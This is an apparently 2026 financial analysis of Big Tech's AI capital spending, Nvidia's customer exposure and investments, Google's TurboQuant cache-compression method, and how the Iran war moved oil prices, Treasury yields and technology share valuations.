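| Three years, 12% return, 50% margin | $589bn |

The chips' useful life matters most, so the argument over it was about more than accounting. The required return matters less. Each extra percentage point adds about $11 billion, so higher interest rates alone would not have ruined the plans.

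The formula's $325 billion is somewhat too high. It applies the 10% return to the full $650 billion every year, although the companies recover part of the money each year. Treating the spending like a five-year loan with equal yearly payments lowers the figure to $286 billion. The formula also assumes that everything wears out in five years, but buildings last much longer. If a third of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years, and the other assumptions stay the same, the simple formula gives $271 billion.

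It is too lenient in another way, because it covers only one year of spending. A company that spends the same amount the next year needs as much new revenue again. After five years of spending $650 billion annually, the four companies would need about $1.6 trillion a year in additional revenue.

All of this has to be revenue the companies would not have had without the spending, and that is hard to measure. Renting out chips through a cloud business produces an obvious return. Meta has no comparable business and expects much of its return to come from better-targeted advertising. Alphabet spends partly to keep people from leaving Google Search for rival chatbots, and nobody can observe the advertising revenue it would otherwise have lost.

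In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft's cloud revenue was $51.5 billion, up 26% from a year earlier. AWS brought in $35.6 billion, up 24%, and Google Cloud $17.7 billion, up 48%. Their combined quarterly revenue had grown by about $23 billion in a year, or $93 billion at an annual rate. That is less than a third of $325 billion, and some of it came from ordinary cloud services and office software. The investment could still pay off, but only if growth sped up a great deal or the equipment lasted a long time.

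### The companies' case, and the OpenAI problem

The companies replied that they were already turning customers away. Hood said that demand exceeded supply, and that Azure would have grown more than 40% if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected the company to remain short of capacity throughout 2026, even as it doubled capex.

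Google Cloud was also becoming more profitable, with its operating margin after depreciation rising from 17.5% to 30.1% in a year. Alphabet had cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, so it could handle many more requests with the same chips. That helps margins as long as prices hold up, but if competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers, they need much more usage to earn the same revenue.

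Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, argued that overbuilding would do little harm because governments and others would buy any spare capacity. This seems too optimistic. They might well buy it, but perhaps at prices too low to recover its cost.

The best evidence for the companies was their backlog, the value of signed contracts they had not yet fulfilled. Google Cloud's backlog rose 55% in a single quarter to $240 billion, and Microsoft's more than doubled in a year to $625 billion. Signed contracts are much firmer evidence of demand than a forecast, and a company with enough of them is building to meet orders it already has.

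But about 45% of Microsoft's backlog, or roughly $281 billion, came from OpenAI. The remaining $344 billion had grown 28%, a healthy rate but far below the 110% growth of the whole backlog. OpenAI could pay for all the computing it had ordered only if its revenue grew enormously or investors kept financing it. Thill told Hood that "everyone's concerned about the exposure." Hood replied that the other 55% was larger and more diversified than most competitors' entire backlogs, and that Microsoft felt good about OpenAI.

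She was right about the other customers, but her answer did not settle whether OpenAI could pay. Microsoft also owned part of OpenAI, as well as supplying it, and reported that the stake added $7.6 billion to its net income in the December quarter. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Microsoft could lose future revenue and the value of its investment at the same time, and it would have to find other tenants for the data centers.

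Later figures make the dependence look less severe, at least for revenue already earned. Microsoft reported in July that its cloud revenue passed $214 billion in the year to June 2026, and that nearly 90% of it came from customers other than "frontier model companies", its term for leading AI developers. Those developers therefore accounted for a little over a tenth of current cloud revenue, or somewhat more than $21 billion, but a much larger share of future contracts. The risk from OpenAI thus mostly concerned the years ahead, as did investors' doubts about Nvidia.

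### What happened after March

The companies responded to investors' doubts by raising their spending plans to about $725 billion in April. By July, Fitzgerald put the total at $720 billion to $745 billion, including $220 billion from Amazon and $195 billion to $205 billion from Alphabet.

Microsoft's July capex figure of about $175 billion was below the more than $190 billion analysts had been expecting because of an accounting change. Microsoft had decided to depreciate its buildings over 25 years instead of 15. Companies commonly treat a lease as a purchase when it covers at least 75% of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases would count as rent and drop out of capex. Hood said the company's plans had not otherwise changed.

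Free cash flow fell, much as the February calculations had implied. Amazon reported only $1.2 billion for the 12 months to March. Its first-quarter net income was $30.3 billion, but that included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic, and the gain brought in no cash to pay for data centers. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow fell from $24.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and −$5.9 billion in the second, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*.

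Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004. Its shares fell more than 7% on 23 July, even though Google Cloud's revenue had risen 82% and easily beaten forecasts (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). An index of the Magnificent Seven fell 4.8% the same day. Jason Lemire, chief investment officer at Bold Wealth Partners, said that investors used to welcome higher capital spending but now wanted less of it.

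The July selloff is better evidence than the February falls that AI spending worried investors. Alphabet's cloud business had done far better than expected, but investors sold anyway after seeing the higher capital spending and the negative cash flow. In February, slower growth at Azure and weaker earnings at Amazon could also have caused the falls.

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Their combined free cash flow for the previous 12 months had fallen 70%, from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion. Amazon's had fallen from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion for the quarter, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking up on parts for its own AI chips. Microsoft's was $18.6 billion for the quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

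Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the worst day in the company's history, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Capex was only part of the reason this time. Alphabet's revenue and earnings had missed forecasts, and Google Search had grown 12% when analysts expected 15%. Search growth and capex are connected because search advertising brings in much of the cash Alphabet spends on AI. Amazon's advertising business also disappointed, and its shares dropped about 7% in late trading. By then, the big technology companies were increasingly borrowing and selling shares to pay for AI, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

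The demand did materialize. Azure's growth rose from 39% at the end of 2025 to 48% in the third quarter of 2026, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. In the second quarter, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses together were adding revenue at a rate of about $95 billion a year, slightly more than those two and AWS combined had been adding at the end of 2025. Google Cloud's backlog had reached $514 billion by midyear, and Microsoft's was $678 billion. All of the growth in Microsoft's backlog over the previous quarter had come from customers other than the leading AI developers, which partly answered the objection about OpenAI.

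Investors who predicted in March that the spending would drain the companies' cash were therefore right, but those who expected demand to run out were wrong, at least through October. Whether the equipment will earn an adequate return is still unknown, because most of what the companies bought in 2026 should be in use until the early 2030s. The required revenue is also rising. The formula gives $365 billion a year for the October plans' midpoint of $730 billion. Analysts in July expected nearly $950 billion of capex in 2027, which would require another $475 billion a year.

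Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thought AWS could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and told investors, "We can fund this plan." Meta described its Muse models as very expensive to run and expected them to become profitable after large gains in efficiency and revenue. Alphabet had committed itself furthest ahead, with $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. Together these came to more than two and a half times its 2025 revenue, so it would struggle to cut back quickly if demand fell short.

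## How doubts about its customers reached Nvidia

Investors feared that the big technology companies would waste money, much of which was going to Nvidia. Amazon's shares fell after it announced its 2026 spending plan on 5 February, but Nvidia's rose 7.9% the next day, as might be expected, since Nvidia would receive part of that spending.

However, one day's trading is weak evidence. The day before Amazon's announcement, Alphabet had announced far more spending than analysts expected, yet Nvidia's shares fell on 5 February to their lowest close of the month. Some of the 7.9% gain was probably a rebound from that fall.

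Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in February that the spending would pay for itself. AI companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that their models read and write, and they need computing to produce them. "Compute is revenues," he said, according to Fortune. He was right that AI companies need chips to make sales, but they can sell many tokens without earning back the cost of those chips, and this worried shareholders.

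### Why orders can fall while AI keeps growing

Nvidia's sales depend heavily on how fast its customers are expanding. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year. If it also wants 30% more chips, it buys 50,000. If it wants only 10% more, it buys 30,000. Its orders are 40% lower in the second case, even though it is still adding chips. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it is one reason makers of industrial equipment have deeper slumps than their customers.

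Nvidia's share price was especially sensitive to such a slowdown. The next 12 months' expected earnings made up only about 5% of the price in March, so raising them by 10% would add about half a percent to the value of the shares. A cut of about half a percent in all later profits would cancel that gain. An investor who thought customers were buying too much too soon could reasonably raise the forecast for 2026 and still sell.

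Nvidia also has to order parts long before it knows what customers will want. It warned in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, that some products took more than twelve months to make and that it might place orders it could not cancel. If demand falls, Nvidia has to write off parts it cannot use. This happened in April 2025, when the American government began requiring a license to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Demand shrank, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations.

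Nvidia's supply commitments stood at $50.3 billion before the increase it reported in February. By the end of October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's cost of revenue that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments equaled more than three years of costs at that rate. Customers did not cut back in 2026, but a cutback at the end of the year would have cost Nvidia far more than one in March.

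### A few large customers

Nvidia's two largest direct customers bought about $47.5 billion and $30.2 billion of its products in fiscal 2026, or 22% and 14% of its revenue. Either could be a server manufacturer supplying several cloud companies, so these figures don't reliably show how much Nvidia depended on the four big spenders. Nvidia acknowledged that a limited number of direct and indirect customers accounted for much of its revenue, and that this might continue.

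Nvidia provided a better measure in May 2026, when it began to split its data-center revenue into two categories. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other covers specialist AI clouds and the data centers of other industries and governments. In the quarter to October, hyperscale customers brought in $60.1 billion, or 52% of Nvidia's total revenue.

The four big spenders' capex was a little over $210 billion in the July to September quarter. Even if they accounted for all of Nvidia's hyperscale revenue, only about 29 cents of each dollar went to Nvidia. This figure is rough because Nvidia's quarter is a month off from theirs and some spending reaches Nvidia through companies that rent computing to the big four. At that rate, a 20% cut in capex would reduce Nvidia's quarterly revenue by about $12 billion, or 10%. At a gross margin of 75%, operating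 income would fall by about $9 billion, or 12%. Nvidia could easily survive that, but investors had priced its shares for growth.

The feared cut did not come in 2026, and Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled. Whether it also became less dependent on a few buyers depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) put the three largest direct customers at 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. The largest share was down from 22%, but the three together still made up 44%.

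There was a clearer change in hyperscale customers' share of data-center revenue, which fell from about 69% to 56% in the year to the October quarter. Hyperscale revenue rose about 71%, while revenue from other data-center customers rose 195%, to $47.5 billion. The hyperscale figures are calculated from the growth rates.

This made Nvidia less exposed to changes in four companies' spending plans, but many of the new buyers were less able to pay from their own cash. Nvidia had warned in its annual report that companies with less capital could struggle to finance large projects. Higher borrowing costs or more cautious lenders could therefore reduce Nvidia's orders even if Amazon and Microsoft kept buying.

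### The trillion-dollar outlook

On 16 March 2026, Huang told investors at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference, that he expected "at least" $1 trillion of revenue through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). That revenue would come from Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of chips, and its successor, Vera Rubin. In October 2025 he had put orders at $500 billion through 2026.

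Fortune (2026) pointed out that the new total covered an extra year, so demand had not doubled in five months. The total also included more than signed orders. Huang described the earlier $500 billion as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders", in remarks quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Sees At Least $1T In Revenue Through 2027* (2026). Nvidia noted in its annual report that customers can also cancel or postpone purchase orders.

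The forecast was also close to what analysts already expected. This comparison assumes that both totals start in early 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue was $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and in March analysts expected total revenue of about $369 billion in fiscal 2027. If data centers supplied 90% of that, their revenue would have to grow about 43% the following year, to about $474 billion, for the total to reach $1 trillion. In August, before Nvidia gave a higher forecast, analysts expected 44% growth for that year. The match is partly luck, since some fiscal 2026 sales were of older chips, but Huang's number was clearly not far above the consensus.

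Nvidia's shares rose about 1.6% on the day of the speech, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Eyes $1 Trillion in Top Two Chip Orders Through 2027* (2026), and barely moved after hours. Particle.news' *Nvidia Pivots to Rack-Scale AI at GTC* attributed the muted response to already high expectations. By the end of the month, the shares were well below their pre-conference level.

The conference is hard to blame for those losses, which came days later and during a war. But it did not remove the main doubt, which was about the years after the boom, because even a completely reliable forecast through 2027 would not cover 2028 or later.

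Nvidia's results beat the outlook. The table combines figures from Nvidia (2026) and its other quarterly reports. The last row uses the company's forecast and assumes that data centers supply 93% of revenue, as they did in October.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | 85% | $75.2bn |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | 106% | $89.0bn |
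| October 2026 | $115.8bn | 103% | $107.6bn |
| January 2027 (forecast) | about $130bn | about 91% | about $121bn |

The four quarters add up to about $424 billion, 15% more than analysts had expected in March. Data-center revenue since the start of fiscal 2026 would reach about $586 billion by the end of January 2027, $414 billion short of $1 trillion. Adjusted for its extra week, the January quarter's pace is about $449 billion a year. Nvidia could therefore reach $1 trillion with almost no further growth, unless older chips made up more than about a fifth of its data-center sales in fiscal 2026. The fear that orders would dry up before the end of 2027 looks badly wrong so far, though the fear about 2028 has not yet been tested.

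### Investing in customers

Nvidia had also begun to finance some of the companies that bought its chips. In fiscal 2026 it invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that bought its products directly or through cloud companies. It also gave $3.5 billion of guarantees to help young companies secure land, power and buildings for data centers. If one of these companies defaults, Nvidia may have to cover the loss or take over the lease.

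In the largest plan, announced in September 2025, Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That averages $10 billion a gigawatt. If each gigawatt contained $35 billion of Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would pay OpenAI $10 billion for shares, and OpenAI, or a cloud company acting for it, would pay Nvidia $35 billion for the equipment. Nvidia would report $35 billion of revenue, $10 billion of which would have been its own money.

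Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier that pays its customers to buy from it can make demand look stronger than it is. In this example, reported sales are 40% higher than the outside money that funded them. Critics often compare these deals to the loans that telecom-equipment makers gave their customers around 2000.

Nvidia described its investments as support for its technology plans and for the wider AI industry, mainly through early-stage startups. These investments make business sense, because a young company with a good model may need more computing than it can afford, and Nvidia has both the cash and an unusually good view of which developers are growing. Nvidia would also profit in the example above even if the OpenAI shares became worthless. At a 75% gross margin, the equipment costs about $9 billion to make, so after paying $10 billion for the shares, Nvidia has $16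 billion more than it started with.

But that answer depends on OpenAI finding the other $25 billion. If OpenAI ran short of money and spent less, Nvidia would lose future sales as well as part of its investment. Nvidia could also sell less to Microsoft, which would need fewer new chips if OpenAI could not pay for the computing it had ordered.

In early 2026, five months after the $100 billion plan was announced, Nvidia wrote in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that it was still finalizing the agreement and gave "no assurance" that it would complete a deal. This made OpenAI's orders look less secure, but it also meant that the plan could not have inflated the revenue Nvidia had already reported.

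The $17.5 billion that Nvidia actually invested in fiscal 2026 was too small to explain its sales, since it equals about 8% of revenue. If all of it had come back as orders, revenue excluding those orders would still have grown by 52%, compared with the reported 65%. The amount that came back was probably smaller, because some of the money went to infrastructure funds and to companies that may buy few chips. But an investment from Nvidia can also help a startup raise money elsewhere, so Nvidia's influence on demand may be larger than the sum it invests.

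The investments had a bigger effect on profit in the next quarter. In the three months to April 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $53.5 billion and "other income" of $15.9 billion, a category the annual report describes as mostly gains and losses on investments. Other income made up about 23% of pre-tax profit, and it could turn into a loss if the companies Nvidia had invested in fell in value. But in the quarter to October, Nvidia reported earnings of $2.70 a share under standard accounting rules and $2.68 on its adjusted measure, so almost all of that quarter's profit came from the business itself.

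The fear that Nvidia was buying its own growth looks exaggerated so far, but it will not be properly tested until Nvidia's customers can no longer raise money easily. The fall in Nvidia's shares in November is weak evidence about those customers' health, because Nvidia had problems of its own at the time. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reported that the shares dropped 14% on 20 November and more than 20% over the week. Huang had resigned earlier that month, and American newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting, though the reports did not establish what the investigation was about. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 25 November.

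### Customers' own chips

Nvidia could suffer even during a continued AI boom if its customers bought fewer of its chips. Google designs AI processors called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it uses itself and rents to cloud customers. Amazon also designs its own chips.

Nvidia's high profits give its customers a strong reason to design their own chips. At a gross margin of 75%, a system that sells for $100 costs Nvidia $25 to make. A customer that could do the same work with its own $50 chip would save half the price, even though its chip cost twice as much to make as Nvidia's. But designing a chip and writing its software is very expensive, so it makes sense only for companies that need huge numbers of chips, and losing those customers would hurt Nvidia most.

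At the time of GTC, Fortune asked how long Nvidia could dominate as the market shifted from training to inference. Training builds a model, and inference runs it for users. Researchers often change their training methods and benefit from Nvidia's flexible chips and familiar software. Inference repeats a narrower set of calculations, so a specialized chip has a better chance of competing there. Nvidia had responded by licensing technology from Groq, a company that designs inference chips, and at GTC it introduced a processor based on Groq's work.

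Nvidia's later results give this fear some support. Its hyperscale revenue rose about 71% in the year to the October quarter, while capital spending at the four big spenders rose 84%. If that revenue had grown as fast as capital spending, it would have been about $4.6 billion higher that quarter, a difference equal to 4% of Nvidia's total sales. Customers' own chips may explain some of the gap, but so may higher spending on buildings or memory, or slight differences in the companies and months the two figures cover.

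Nvidia's prices show little sign of competition yet. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. The company forecast a drop to 71–72% for the next quarter, but rising parts costs or the cost of launching new systems could cause that as easily as price cuts. At most, Nvidia was losing a little ground among its biggest customers, and strong sales to everyone else more than made up for it.

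### TurboQuant and the fall in memory shares

On 24 March 2026 Google publicized TurboQuant, a method for running language models with less memory. Shares in memory-chip makers fell over the following days. Quartz reported that Samsung lost nearly 5%, SK Hynix 6% and Japan's Kioxia almost 6%. Micron and Sandisk fell in the United States. If AI needed less hardware for the same work, customers might also have less reason to buy Nvidia's systems.

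TurboQuant compresses a language model's working memory, called the KV cache. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. For every earlier token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter most, then combines their values. Storing the lists avoids recalculating them, but the cache grows with every token, and in a long conversation it can take up as much memory as the model itself.

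*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of bits used for each number in the cache. A few of the numbers are much larger than the rest, so rounding them directly would work badly. The method first randomly rotates each list of numbers, which spreads the information evenly and makes the numbers follow a predictable, roughly bell-shaped pattern. It can then round each number to one of a few levels worked out in advance. Rounding can also distort the comparisons a model makes between lists, so one version of the method uses one bit per number to correct this.

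The researchers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using a collection of long-text tasks called LongBench:

| Bits per number | Compression | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | none | 50.06 |
| 3.5 | 4.6 times | 50.06 |
| 2.5 | 6.4 times | 49.44 |

Google claimed slightly more in its publicity than the paper supports. The researchers said the method could shrink memory needs at least sixfold with "zero accuracy loss", according to Stocktwits' *MU, SNDK, WDC, STX*. The paper's LongBench results support a 4.6-fold reduction with no loss of accuracy, or a sixfold reduction with a small loss.

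The saving also applies only to the cache. Llama's 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Based on the model's published design, a cache for 104,000 tokens, the length of the longest text in one of the paper's tests, takes up another 13.6 gigabytes. Compressing the cache to 3.5 bits cuts the total by 36%, from about 30 gigabytes to 19. The saving is larger when many people use the same copy of the model, because each conversation needs its own cache. With ten conversations of that length at once, total memory falls by about 70%.

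Further savings of this kind will be harder to find. Zandieh and colleagues proved that their method's average squared error is at most 2.7 times the lowest error any method could guarantee for every input. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the error, so even a perfect method could save only about 0.7 bits more per number while guaranteeing the same error for every input. A method that exploited patterns in a particular model's data might do better.

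TurboQuant is a weak explanation for the whole fall in memory shares. The paper dates from April 2025, so specialists had had eleven months to read it. Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026) reported on 27 March that Micron's shares had dropped more than 20% over six straight sessions, a run that began before Google's announcement. Micron's losses before the announcement had followed strong results, which puzzled investors.

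Profit-taking probably made the reaction worse. Samsung's shares had risen 200% in a year and those of Micron and SK Hynix more than 300%, according to Digital Today, so many shareholders had large gains to protect. Ben Barringer of the asset manager Quilter Cheviot saw TurboQuant as a gradual development that did not undermine the industry.

Cheaper computing can also raise demand for chips. If a method lets each chip serve twice as many users, the same amount of use requires half as many chips. But serving each user also costs less, and if lower prices cause use to more than double, Nvidia's customers need more chips than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Developers can also spend the savings on better products. Ray Wang, an analyst at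 the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that removing a bottleneck would lead to more powerful models, which would need advanced hardware.

The argument is weaker for memory makers than for Nvidia. Memory is only part of the cost of running a model, so a 4.6-fold cut in cache memory lowers the total cost by much less. Usage would still have to rise 4.6-fold to restore demand for that memory, unless developers filled the space with longer conversations or larger models. Nvidia could gain from a smaller increase in usage wherever computing speed, rather than memory, limited a chip's output.

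Alphabet had already gone through something similar on a larger scale. Even after the 78% cut in the cost of serving its Gemini models, it planned to roughly double its capex and still expected to be short of capacity. Better models and new products were also attracting users, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of lower costs, but it shows that growth in demand could more than offset a very large gain in efficiency.

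Later evidence also supports this. Nvidia's revenue growth accelerated after March, and by early July investors were selling its shares partly to buy those of memory makers, the companies TurboQuant had supposedly hurt most.

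## How the Iran war affected technology shares

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026. Nvidia's business has little to do with oil, and the war affected its shares mostly through interest rates. Fighting in the Persian Gulf raised the price of oil, which made the Federal Reserve less likely to cut rates. Government bond yields rose, which lowered the present value of profits companies would earn years later.

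### The war and the price of oil

Iran responded to the attack by cutting off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, normally the route out of the Gulf for about a fifth of the world's oil. S&P Global reported that no ships crossed on 21 March and only two the next day. OPEC produced 7.3 million fewer barrels of oil a day in March than in February, according to Zawya's *WTI June Brent crude futures settle down*.

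In late March, hopes of peace rose and collapsed within days, sometimes within hours. President Trump had threatened to strike Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait. Early on Monday 23 March, he announced "productive" talks and postponed the strikes for five days. Oil immediately fell about 13%, and S&P 500 futures were up 2.1% (Enna, *War in Iran*, 2026). Within the hour, Iranian media denied that there were any talks.

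Washington then sent Iran a 15-point peace proposal, which Iran rejected. The S&P 500 fell 1.7% on Thursday 26 March. Trump extended his deadline to 6 April after trading closed that day, but the index fell another 1.7% on Friday, when American and Israeli forces struck Iranian nuclear sites and steel plants. The following Tuesday it rose 2.9% on reports that the war might end soon.

The oil prices in the table are for Brent crude, the international benchmark. They come from China Daily (2026), S&P Global, Business Recorder's *Oil prices drop 2pc* (2026), Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) and Zawya. The yields come mostly from the Associated Press.

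| Date | Brent, nearest delivery month | 10-year Treasury yield | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb | about $70 | 3.97% | Last session before the attack |
| 19 Mar | $108.65 | – | Brent's highest close since July 2022 |
| 23 Mar | $99.94 | – | Trump announces talks, Iran denies them |
| 25 Mar | $102.22 | 4.33% | Iran reviews the American proposal |
| 26 Mar | about $108 | up to 4.43% | Hopes of a ceasefire fade |
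| 27 Mar | $112.57 | 4.43% | New strikes on Iran |
| 31 Mar | $118.35 | 4.3% | Reports that the war might end |

The Associated Press gave a lower Brent price for 26 March, $101.89, almost certainly because it used the contract for June delivery. The table uses the May contract, which was then the nearest. Oil for June was about $6 cheaper, which suggests that traders expected the shortage to ease. By 31 March the gap had grown to more than $14, but few people were still trading the May contract, which expired that day. The nearest contract rose 64% in March, the largest monthly gain in records going back to 1988.

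### From oil to interest rates

By 22 March, gasoline in the United States cost an average of $3.94 a gallon, 34% more than a month earlier, and diesel had risen 41%. Higher fuel prices also raise the cost of deliveries, fertilizer and heating. The Federal Reserve tends to keep interest rates higher when inflation is a threat. Before the war, traders expected it to cut rates twice in 2026. By 27 March they expected no cuts and saw a roughly 25% chance of a rise at its October meeting, Reuters reported.

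A Treasury yield is the yearly return investors earn by lending to the American government. In most crises investors buy Treasuries, which pushes yields down, but this time they sold. In the war's first month the two-year yield rose by 0.54 percentage points, the 10-year by 0.49 and the 30-year by 0.36, according to CME Group's *Why are investors divided over the path of Treasury yields* (2026). The two-year yield usually follows expected Fed policy most closely, so its larger rise fits the change in rate expectations.

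Bond prices suggest that fear of inflation accounted for the smaller part of the rise in yields, although news reports usually blamed it. The yield on inflation-protected government bonds, known as TIPS, is a return on top of inflation, or a real yield. Subtracting it from the yield on ordinary government bonds gives a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. In the war's first two weeks, expected inflation over the next 10 years rose by 0.11 percentage points to 2.36%, Enna (2026) reported in *Chaos of war bolsters 10-year real yield heading into this week’s auction*. The 10-year real yield rose more, from 1.72% to 1.90%.

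Later in March, expected inflation even fell slightly while yields kept climbing. FRED's *5-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* (2026) shows the five-year measure falling from 2.63% on 20 March to 2.56% on 26 March. *7Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) shows the seven-year real yield rising from 1.42% to 1.84% between 27 February and 27 March, and *20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) shows the 20-year rising from 2.19% to 2.57% over the same period. The 10-year real yield probably rose by about 0.4 points too, which would be roughly four fifths of the increase in the ordinary yield.

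Bond investors seem to have expected a temporary burst of inflation. Inflation jumped from 2.4% in February to 4.2% in May. But investors also expected the Fed to respond with higher rates, which raise real yields. Econbrowser's *The Change in 10 Year Yields* (2026) estimated that expectations of higher real rates accounted for 0.15 points of the 0.22-point rise in the 10-year real yield by the end of April.

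Investors had also become less willing to lend to the government. The Treasury auctioned $183 billion of notes in the last full week of March and had to pay more interest than the market had expected. Demand for the two-year notes was the weakest in two years, according to LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026).

Higher yields hurt shares less when they come from higher expected inflation, because investors can also expect companies to raise prices and earn more dollars. A rise in real yields has no such offset unless economic growth also speeds up, and few people expected the war to cause that.

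### From yields to share prices

The valuation formula used earlier for Nvidia assumed that a company pays out all its profit. The general version allows for any payout, the share of profit that goes to shareholders:

P/E = payout ÷ (discount rate − growth)

The formula comes from adding up an endless series of payments. Suppose the next yearly payment is D, payments grow at a rate g, and investors require a return of r. The price is then

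D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before it. If r is larger than g, the terms shrink and the series adds up to D/(r − g). Since D is the payout multiplied by expected earnings, dividing the price by expected earnings gives the formula.

A company that pays out all its profit, with growth of 6% and a discount rate of 10%, has a P/E of 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06) = 25. If real yields rise by 0.4 percentage points, as they did in March, and investors raise their discount rate by the same amount, the P/E drops to 1 ÷ (0.104 − 0.06) = 22.7. The share price falls about 9% even though profit forecasts haven't changed.

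A company that pays out half its profit would have a P/E half as high, but the percentage fall would be the same. The starting gap matters much more. A company with a gap of 3.0 points would lose 12%, and one with a gap of 6.0 would lose 6%.

Fast-growing companies have the smallest gaps because more of their value lies in the distant future, and the effect of a higher discount rate compounds every year. The next table shows what a future payment of $100 is worth today.

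| Payment due in | Value at 10% | Value at 10.4% | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $90.91 | $90.58 | 0.4% |
| 10 years | $38.55 | $37.18 | 3.6% |
| 20 years | $14.86 | $13.82 | 7.0% |
| 30 years | $5.73 | $5.14 | 10.3% |

In theory, higher yields could account for the S&P 500's entire 7.4% loss in the first month of the war, but the formula makes this look more certain than it is.

The 9% estimate assumes that the higher rate lasts forever. If investors had expected the extra 0.4 points to last only two years, the example company's shares would have lost about 0.7%. The rise in the 20-year real yield suggests that bond investors expected more than a brief increase, or wanted extra compensation for the risk of being wrong.

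The discount rate for shares also includes a reward for risk, which can change quickly while bond yields barely move. On 31 March the S&P 500 rose 2.9% on hopes of peace. The average real yield on Treasuries with more than 10 years to maturity slipped only from 2.64% to 2.62%, according to FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* (2026). Under the formula, that drop would lift the index by roughly 0.4% at its multiple of about 19. Most of the jump must have come from something else, probably relief about the war.

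An explanation based on yields fits the day before even less well. On Monday 30 March the same real yield fell from 2.72% to 2.64%, which should have helped technology shares. MNI's *US TSYS* described that morning's market moves as more like an ordinary scare, with investors buying Treasuries. Yet Nvidia fell another 1.4%, to the close that put it in a bear market. Rising yields did not cause that day's fall, whatever their effect on Nvidia earlier in the month.

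In the month to 27 March, the S&P 500's technology sector fell 6.3%, less than the index as a whole, according to LPL Research. Industrial companies lost 9.8% and health-care companies 10.1%. The formula seems to predict that technology shares would fall furthest. The likely reason they did not is that the sector's multiple had already fallen nearly to the index's. Similar multiples imply similar gaps, so a rise in yields should have hurt both about equally.

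The technology sector's name is also misleading, because index compilers put Alphabet and Meta in communication services, which fell 11.4%, and Amazon and Tesla among consumer companies. Even the larger fall in communication services is poor evidence for the formula, since Meta's losses in court and its layoffs had little to do with interest rates.

### Costs, supplies and spending

At the end of March, the war's other possible harms to technology companies were mostly fears, and there is little sign of such harm in later figures.

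Data centers use huge amounts of electricity, and natural gas is America's largest source of it. The price of American natural gas had risen only about 8% in a month and was still 16% lower than at the start of the year. A one-gigawatt data center that runs all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour has a power bill of about $526 million. If that bill rose by the full 8%, the center would pay $42 million more. If the center held $35 billion of Nvidia equipment that lasted five years, the increase would equal 0.6% of the equipment's yearly cost. Data centers in countries that import their gas were more exposed to higher gas prices.

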